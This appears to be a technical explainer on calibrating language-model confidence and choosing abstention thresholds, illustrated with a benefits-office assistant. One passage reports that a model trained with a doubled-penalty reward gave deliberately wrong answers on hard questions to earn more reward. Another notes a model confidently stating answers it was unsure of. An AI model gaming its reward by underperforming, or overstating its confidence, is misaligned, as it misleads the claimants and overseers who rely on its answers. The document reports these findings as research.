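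Suppose the claimant's "help with rent" could mean either of two schemes. If the model always answers "keep" for one scheme and always "lose" for the other, the total entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and all of it comes from disagreement between the readings. The assistant should ask her which scheme she is on. If the answers are split evenly between "keep" and "lose" under both readings, the total is again 0.69, but all of it comes from uncertainty within each reading. Asking her would not help, so the question should go to a case worker.

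This calculation is only as reliable as the model's answers. A model that knows neither scheme's rules may happen to guess "keep" for one and "lose" for the other, and the calculation would then count the model's ignorance as ambiguity. The model may also repeat one wrong answer under both readings, which would hide a real ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues on such grounds that answers can be a misleading sign of ambiguity, and measures uncertainty over the plausible interpretations of the question without generating any answers. This check also takes less computation, because the system doesn't have to answer every reading of a question it may send back to the claimant. The assistant could run it first, ask her about the scheme if the readings diverge, and use one of the other scores on the clarified question.

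## Turning a score into a probability of being right

Suppose the benefits office can accept one wrong answer in ten, so it has the system answer whenever the model states a confidence of 0.9 or more. This works only if such answers are right at least nine times in ten. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave leading models a quiz on reading charts and asked how sure they were of each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini only 84.3%. The quiz had only 102 answers per model, but the 13-point gap in accuracy is large.

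Calibration can correct a model's stated confidence. In Shen's study, Qwen2.5-14B gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 0.90, which calibration lowered to 0.696. A system that answered whenever the raw confidence was at least 0.9 would have given this answer.

Most calibration work uses confidence rather than uncertainty, so $c$ denotes confidence from here on. The system answers when $c$ is at or above the threshold.

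### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(b)$, with the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(b)$. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$ out of the total $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

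In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They dropped 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model then resolved nine of the other 87.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share resolved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
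|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513 (before rounding), which is very poor. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model was much better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many it would resolve. That AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

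The ECE depends on where the bins start and end. Suppose the benefits assistant gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88, of which 78 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so the ECE is zero. If the office splits the bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10. The gap is also unreliable in a bin with few answers. The top bin in the table holds one problem, so its gap could only have been 0.1 or 0.9.

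Averaging over bins can hide the errors that matter most for a threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. But among answers with near-maximum confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini. An office that sent out only the most confident answers could have relied on GPT-5.2's confidence almost as stated, but not Gemini's. Averaging can also hide overconfidence on one subject when the model is underconfident on another, or a difference in calibration between short and long answers.

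ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoid bins by using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model minimizes its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. But the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a poor score could result from poor calibration, poor discrimination or both.

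### Three calibration maps

A calibration map $g$ turns a raw confidence $c$ into a calibrated one, $\hat c = g(c)$. The office fits it on the calibration set and applies it to new answers. Two of the three standard maps work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds $z$ back into a probability.

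Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, the temperature $T > 0$:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With $T = 2$ the confidence becomes 0.81, and with $T = 10$ it becomes 0.57. A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. (This temperature is different from the setting of the same name that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.) Shen chose the $T$ that gave the lowest ECE on the calibration set. Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits only one number, but it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other.

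Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

$$\hat c = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big).$$

The office finds $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression on answers marked right or wrong. With $a = 1$ and $b = -4$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.26, which no temperature could achieve. The curve still has a fixed shape, and the true relation between confidence and accuracy may not follow it. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, or higher on wrong answers, the fitted $a$ may be zero or negative, which would flatten or reverse the ranking. With either map, the office also has to cap a stated confidence of 100% at slightly less, because its log-odds are infinite.

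Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It fits the step function that best matches the right and wrong marks without ever going down as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 60%, 75% and 65% of them, respectively, are right. Because the share of right answers falls between 0.8 and 0.9, isotonic regression merges those two groups, and the calibrated confidences are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70. The office can then no longer set a threshold that separates the two groups. The fall may also have been due to chance, which is a common problem when the calibration set is small.

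### Why calibration leaves the ranking unchanged

A calibration map is strictly increasing if a higher raw confidence always gives a higher calibrated one. Temperature scaling has this property, and Platt scaling has it when $a$ is positive. A strictly increasing map can't improve how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

If a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer before the map is applied, it still does afterwards, and if the two are tied, they stay tied. The AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so the map doesn't change it.

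Because $g$ is strictly increasing, any threshold $\tau$ on the raw confidence satisfies $c_i \ge \tau$ exactly when $g(c_i) \ge g(\tau)$. A threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the calibrated confidence therefore selects the same answers as a threshold of $\tau$ on the raw confidence.

The reverse also holds. For any threshold on the calibrated confidence, find the answer that passes with the lowest confidence, and use its raw confidence as the raw threshold. The same answers pass. (If none pass, any raw threshold above the highest confidence does the same job.)

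Coverage and selective risk depend only on which answers pass, so the office can reach exactly the same combinations of the two after calibration as before. If its lowest possible error rate at 75% coverage was 8%, it will still be 8%.

Calibration lets the office interpret its threshold as a probability. If the calibrated confidence is accurate, an answer at the 0.9 threshold has a 90% chance of being right, and answers above it are right at least 90% of the time on average. The office can then set the threshold based on the harm a wrong answer does, instead of finding by trial and error that 0.97 on one model's scale is about the same as 0.8 on another's.

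### How calibration worked on eleven small models

Shen tested the three maps on eleven downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two sets of multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence in each answer, for a total of 25,168 predictions. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions on which common misconceptions point to a wrong answer. Shen used 200 questions from each set for calibration and tested on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA.

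The right option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so a program that always picked A would have scored 100%. Shen corrected this flaw by shuffling the options, after which the same program scored 24.8%.

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, while accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8%. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a confidence that hardly changed, not because they expressed more doubt. These are six of the 22 combinations of model and task:

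| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.581 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
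| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Temperature scaling failed on the weakest models, and more tuning could not have fixed this. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, all its log-odds are positive. Dividing them by $T$ keeps them positive, so every calibrated confidence is still above 0.5. The mean confidence therefore exceeds the accuracy by more than $0.5 - \text{accuracy}$, and the ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the lower limit is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and the best temperature reduced the ECE to 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the search reached the highest temperature Shen allowed, 100. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit, because $b$ can shift all the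 confidences below 0.5.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE to about 0.02 in the best cases. Temperature scaling did slightly better in six of the 22 combinations in the published figures, although Shen writes that Platt scaling beat it throughout. Calibration made Qwen2.5-14B a little worse on ARC, where its raw confidence was already accurate. Numbers fitted on 200 calibration questions contain some chance error, which can outweigh the small gain available to a well-calibrated model.

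Isotonic regression gave a similar ECE, but it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases. With one level, the office can only answer everything or nothing. All the fitted Platt maps were strictly increasing, so they kept every level.

None of this made the errors easier to find. The AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655, and Platt scaling left it unchanged, as the proof shows it must. For most of these models, a well-calibrated confidence is little more than the model's average accuracy assigned to every answer.

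### Moving a threshold to another task

An office might calibrate its assistant on housing questions and then use the same threshold for childcare questions. Shen tested a similar transfer with five models. The threshold was chosen to give the highest coverage on ARC with at most 20% errors, then applied to TruthfulQA. The calibrated columns use temperature scaling, fitted separately for each task.

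| Model | Coverage, raw | Selective risk, raw | Coverage, calibrated | Selective risk, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | none |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

With the raw scores, all five models exceeded the 20% error target on TruthfulQA. The two Qwen models and Gemma 3 12B made errors on fewer than 20% of the science questions, so a threshold that withheld almost no answers met the target there. That threshold also withheld almost no answers on TruthfulQA. Separate calibration brought Gemma 3 12B close to the target, but only by withholding about two thirds of its answers. The calibration made no real difference to Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.519.

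The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, which is almost no change, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which lowers the model's confidence sharply. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern that would produce this difference. Where this pattern holds, a threshold set on easy questions will be too lenient for hard ones.

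Fitting a separate temperature for each task barely improved calibration over using one temperature for everything. In the 14 combinations where temperature scaling could work, the mean ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each model on each task. The office should therefore recalibrate whenever it changes the model or adds a new kind of question. Shen's thresholds with a statistical guarantee are also specific to one model and one task.

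### Calibration of long answers

Results for multiple-choice answers may not hold for longer text, such as a letter to a claimant. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores on 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions, from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the simplest question set to 2,403 on the hardest.

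Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability was close to zero however good the answer was, because it multiplies together hundreds of token confidences, each below one. Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated across models and tasks.

This is good evidence for using agreement, but the questions suited the method. The responses were long, but each ended in a number or a verdict on one answer option, so a program could compare and mark them. A letter about rent help may contain six claims and no final answer to compare. Agreement also stays high when a model repeats the same mistake. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that it did not generally harm calibration on their tasks.

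They also distinguish overconfidence from what they call polarization, in which nearly all the scores collapse to the same value. A map can correct overconfidence if the scores still rank the answers to some extent, but it can't restore a lost ranking. Polarized scores may have a low ECE if that value is near the model's accuracy, so the office should check the spread of the scores before trusting it.

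### How training changes calibration

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This later stage, called post-training, often damages calibration. Müller and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to each answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all of it on one letter, while the base models spread it more widely. Mistral's models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also put almost all of the probability on one letter, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly did not. The comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

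Studies that follow a model through its training come closer to explaining overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked open models based on Mistral and Llama, and found that training on preferences between pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and its measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even as the model's reasoning improved. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than training on example answers did, but left the model overconfident. It suggests that the starting model rarely gives a right answer with modest confidence, so reinforcement learning has few such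 answers to reward.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, so overconfidence costs nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards that depend on the confidence $c$ as well. One of them pays $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

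$$p\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) - (1-p)c^2,$$

which is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it does better still by raising that chance.

Doubling the penalty terms upsets the balance between the two parts of the reward. The best expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns zero, so the model earns more on hard questions by being wrong on purpose. This happened in practice. On the hardest questions in a set that required reasoning over documents, Qwen2.5-3B got 21.0% right when trained for correctness alone, 20.3% with the balanced reward and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. The balanced reward also gave much better calibration in mathematics. Tan, Lin and colleagues tested only models of about two to four billion parameters,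 so it is unclear how well this would work on a large one.

### Calibration of frontier models

Brier scores vary widely among the leading commercial models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than this guessing strategy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, scored 0.367.

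GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the unanswerable questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence even though their guesses were right more often than that. This underconfidence is fairly harmless for a benefits office.

Newer models can still be overconfident. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An office that rents such a model usually can't retrain it, but it can mark the model's answers to a few hundred of the office's past questions as right or wrong, then fit a Platt map to the stated confidence.

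## Choosing the threshold for answering

With calibrated scores, the office knows roughly how likely each answer is to be right, but it still has to decide how high that probability must be for the model to answer. It can calculate the threshold from the harm done by a wrong answer and the harm done by abstaining. If it can't put numbers on those harms, it can set a limit on the error rate and use the most lenient threshold that stays within it.

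### Chow's rule

Suppose the office scores each outcome by the hours of people's time it takes up, and counts a right answer as zero. If the assistant abstains, the claimant with the shop job spends about 2 hours getting an answer elsewhere. If it wrongly tells her that she would keep her rent help, she and the staff later spend about 20 hours sorting out the debt.

Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. Giving the answer has an expected cost of $20(1-p)$ hours, and abstaining costs 2 hours whatever $p$ is. The assistant should therefore answer when

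$$20(1-p) \le 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.9.$$

With any other costs, the same steps give

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\text{cost of abstaining}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}.$$

This is Chow's rule, from his work on machines that read characters. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the office could measure them in pounds instead of hours.

| Situation | Cost of abstaining | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
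|---|---|---|---|
| The rent question above | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |
| A wrong answer could lose the claimant her home | 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| A wrong answer is easy to put right | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| The office is closed for a week, so nobody else can help | 6 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Abstaining does as much harm as a wrong answer | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The threshold can differ from question to question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) expresses the rule using a rejection cost $c(x)$ that depends on the input $x$, on a scale where a wrong answer has a loss of 1. The assistant could use a threshold of 0.75 for a question about opening hours and 0.98 for one about an eviction, as long as it can distinguish the two kinds of question.

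The office doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. With a threshold of 0.9, it makes no difference whether an answer has a 93% or a 99% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for two possible labels and uses it to avoid estimating the probabilities at all. For the office, calibration therefore matters most for scores near the threshold.

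Chow's rule needs costs and exact probabilities. The office can only estimate the probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the costs as usually unknown in practice. Small errors in the probabilities do little damage. If the office estimates 0.90 for an answer whose true probability is 0.85, giving it loses 3 hours on average, compared with 2 for abstaining. A wrong cost estimate can matter more because it moves the threshold for every question. The flat 2 hours for abstaining also leaves out mistakes by the case workers who take over deferred questions.

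An office that can't say how much worse a wrong answer is than a withheld one can still work out the ratio its threshold implies. Chow showed in 1970 that, under the optimal rule, the slope of the curve relating the error rate to the rejection rate equals the rejection threshold, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) also uses. Both rates are shares of all questions, and the threshold is the chance of error above which an answer is withheld. If the threshold is 0.10, about one in ten of the answers right at the threshold is wrong, so withholding ten more of them prevents about one wrong answer.

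Suppose the case workers have only fifty slots a day, so the office has to let the assistant answer every question it has at least a 0.8 chance of getting right. One in five of the answers at the threshold is then wrong, so the office is acting as if a wrong answer is only five times as bad as withholding one. If the office believes a wrong answer is actually ten times as bad, it has a reason to hire more case workers or to let the assistant abstain on some questions that can't be passed on to them.

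### A threshold is not an average

Chow's rule applies its threshold to each answer, and this threshold is easily confused with the average accuracy of the answers that pass. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, and argues from this comparison that accuracy on answered questions means little unless coverage is held fixed.

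Of the office's 200 daily questions, the model with 5% coverage answers ten and gets 0.1 of them wrong on average. At 2 hours for each abstention and 20 for each wrong answer, the office loses an expected 382 hours a day. The model with 80% coverage answers 160 and gets 16 wrong, so the office loses 400 hours. It would also lose 400 hours if the model abstained on every question, so this model saves no time, even though 90% of its answers are right and the office's threshold is 0.9. Some of its answers presumably have less than a 0.9 chance of being right, and withholding those would save time. If a wrong answer took only 10 hours, the totals would be 381 hours at 5% coverage and 240 at 80%.

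### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible threshold. To draw it, the office sorts marked answers from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest, adds them one at a time, and calculates the coverage and selective risk after each. The table shows the results for ten invented answers whose scores are estimated chances of error. The last column shows what the selective risk would have been if the scores had ranked all seven right answers ahead of the three wrong ones.

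| Answers given | Score of the last one | Marked | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | wrong | 40% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.12 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | right | 70% | 0.143 | 0 |
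| 8 | 0.35 | wrong | 80% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.45 | right | 90% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Selective risk can fall as well as rise as coverage increases. Here it jumps to 0.25 at the fourth answer, then falls to 0.143 after three more correct answers. If the office will accept an observed risk of 0.15, it can answer 30% or 70% of the questions, but not 50%. Shen proves that the most lenient threshold within the limit gives the highest coverage even when the risk rises and falls, so the office should choose 70%. A search that stopped at the first threshold that exceeded the limit would have chosen 30%.

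The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. With ten answers, the area is roughly the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.153. A perfect ranking would give 0.065, and random scores would give 0.30 on average, the error rate of the whole set. A lower area is better, but areas are hard to compare between models because a model that makes fewer errors has a lower area even if its scores are random.

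The prediction-rejection ratio corrects for this. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, plot the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the uncertain ones, take the area under that curve, and compute

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

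If a right answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average quality is one minus the selective risk. The three areas for the ten answers are 0.847, 0.700 and 0.935, and the ratio is 0.147/0.235, or about 0.62. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one, and negative for a score that tends to rank wrong answers ahead of right ones. It also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation, where the AUROC would need a cutoff between right and wrong.

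The ratio depends on where the curve stops. In the comparison of sixteen scores described earlier, Goloburda and colleagues rejected at most three quarters of the answers. If the office stopped its curve with three of its ten answers left, the ratio would fall from 0.62 to 0.50, because the three right answers at the top would count for less.

Both measures average over all the thresholds the office might use, but it will use only one. A score with the better ratio can still have the higher error rate at 75% coverage. Researchers need such averages to compare scores, but the office should look at the part of the curve with coverage levels it can manage.

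### Certifying an error rate

The office could answer three of the ten questions without error, but three right answers are too few to show that it could answer 30% of all questions without error. Even if 30% of such answers were wrong, three in a row would be right about a third of the time. The office needs an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for luck, which it can calculate with the Clopper-Pearson method.

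Suppose that 100 answers from the calibration set pass the threshold and all of them are right. If the true error rate above the threshold is $r$, and the questions are independent, the chance of 100 right answers in a row is $(1-r)^{100}$. The office picks a small probability $\delta$ of being misled, say 0.05, and finds the error rate at which a clean record would be exactly that unlikely:

$$(1-r)^{100} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295.$$

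The office can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 3%, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

With $k$ errors among $n$ answers, the bound is the error rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

Five errors in 100 answers give an observed error rate of 5% and an upper bound of 10.2%. Statistical software usually solves the equation with the inverse of the beta distribution, as Shen does.

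These figures hold for one threshold that the office fixed before it looked at the marks. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, it has 20 chances to be misled. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by 20. Each bound then fails with a probability of at most 0.0025, so the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 0.05. With 100 right answers, the corrected bound is

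$$r = 1 - 0.0025^{1/100} \approx 0.058.$$

After correcting for testing several thresholds, the office can promise an error rate of at most 5.8%, instead of 3%, from the same 100 right answers. With five errors, the corrected bound is 14.4%. An office that takes its threshold from Chow's rule does not need this correction because it tests only one threshold. It must then fit the calibration map on different questions from those used in the test, because otherwise the test marks would affect which answers pass at 0.9.

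Shen's procedure uses the same 200 questions to fit a Platt map and to choose the threshold. This is valid because the correction covers every confidence level in the calibration set. A strictly increasing map doesn't change which answers pass at each level, so it adds no new sets of answers to choose from. Isotonic regression merges levels based on which answers were marked correct, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

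With errors limited to 20% at 95% confidence, the procedure found an acceptable threshold for only three of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task. For the other 19, it would have deferred everything.

| Model and task | Coverage on new questions | Selective risk on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

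At an error limit of 10%, no combination passed, although Qwen2.5-14B made errors on only about 8% of the science questions. The calibration set was too small to certify that the true error rate was below 10%. With 200 answers and 20 candidate thresholds, a system that answers every question can make at most eight errors (4%) and still pass. A system with an 8% error rate would make about 16 on average.

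Whether a model gets a certificate probably also depends on which calibration questions happen to be drawn. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the new science questions but got no certificate.

The certified threshold for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA was a calibrated confidence of 0.702, so an answer that just passes has about a 30% chance of being wrong. The system can still meet its certified error limit of 20% because answers with higher confidence bring the average down. An office that assigns a cost of 2 to withholding an answer and 20 to giving a wrong one would want to withhold an answer that just passes. A limit on the error rate is easier to explain to a minister than a pair of costs, but it can let through individual answers that aren't worth the risk.

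### Abstention with provable guarantees

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to any uncertainty score, calibrated or not. The office lists $K$ candidate thresholds in advance, computes an upper bound for each with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$, and picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, the method reports that it cannot meet the limit. *COIN* (2025) likewise picks the largest uncertainty threshold whose upper bound stays below the limit.

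Dong and Shinnou also tried a looser bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed error rate. With a single threshold and 100 answers, all correct, it gives 12.2%, four times the Clopper-Pearson bound.

One study tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. It split each set in half at random 100 times, chose the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. With the Clopper-Pearson bound and a 10% limit on the error rate, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.8% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, with an error rate of 9.0%. Its error rate would have been 27.1% if it had answered every question. For the older Vicuna-7B, which was wrong on 41% of the questions, the method found no acceptable threshold in 66 of the 100 splits at the same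 limit, and in none of the splits did it find one at a limit of 5%.

However, the experiments don't quite match the proof. Dong and Shinnou used $\delta$ without dividing it by $K$. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which tries the thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes. Most of the measured error rates still stayed within the limit. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a limit of 5%, where the algorithm found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. A threshold that passes so rarely has probably passed by luck, which dividing by $K$ is meant to prevent.

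In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) instead bound the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Abstentions count towards the total but not as errors, so this rate equals the selective risk multiplied by the coverage.

Their choice makes the mathematics easier. Selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter, as the ten answers showed, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search method of Geifman and El-Yaniv can fail for this reason. The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly can only fall or stay the same when it answers less. The office can then use a simple rule. With $n$ calibration questions, of which the system answers $E$ wrongly at a given threshold, it picks the most lenient threshold with

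$$\frac{E+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 200 questions and a limit of 10%, $E$ can be at most 19. The extra 1 stands for the next claimant's question. If her question comes from the same source as the other 200, any of the 201 could equally well have been the new one, so the rule counts hers as an error in advance and treats all 201 as one set.

The basic guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the office might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set may lead to a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability for the set the office actually has, but these need a wider margin. With one of these margins and a limit of 10%, the system abstained on every question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, even after calibration on 300 questions.

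A system can satisfy the conformal limit while many of its answers are wrong, because the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. With 800 calibration questions from TriviaQA, a limit of 10% and a score that counts agreeing samples, Google's Gemini Pro abstained on 65.3% of the test questions and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of all test questions, which is within the limit. But it answered only 34.7% of the questions, so about one in five of its answers was wrong.

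The guarantee holds with any score, but a poor score makes the system abstain more often. One test used Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about people's timetables that often led to long answers, with a limit of 5% and a calibration set of 3,200 questions. The system abstained on 33.1% of the questions with the agreement score and 61.4% with sequence probability.

### Separate limits for separate mistakes

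Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false assumption. A claimant may ask when her "shop workers' supplement" will arrive although no such scheme exists, and a model can reply as fluently as it would to any other question. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had lower confidence on Reddit questions with false assumptions than on other Reddit questions. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

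A single threshold on confidence is therefore a poor filter for such questions. Wagner uses two thresholds, one on confidence and one on a probe that estimates from the model's activations whether the question has an answer. He requires that at most 15% of the unanswerable questions get an answer and that at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable questions get through. He certifies both limits with Clopper-Pearson bounds, computed on questions he didn't use to train the probe or choose the thresholds.

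On Llama-3.1-8B, the pair of thresholds met both limits and let through 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for the best certified threshold on confidence alone. The test set had only 16 correct answers, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

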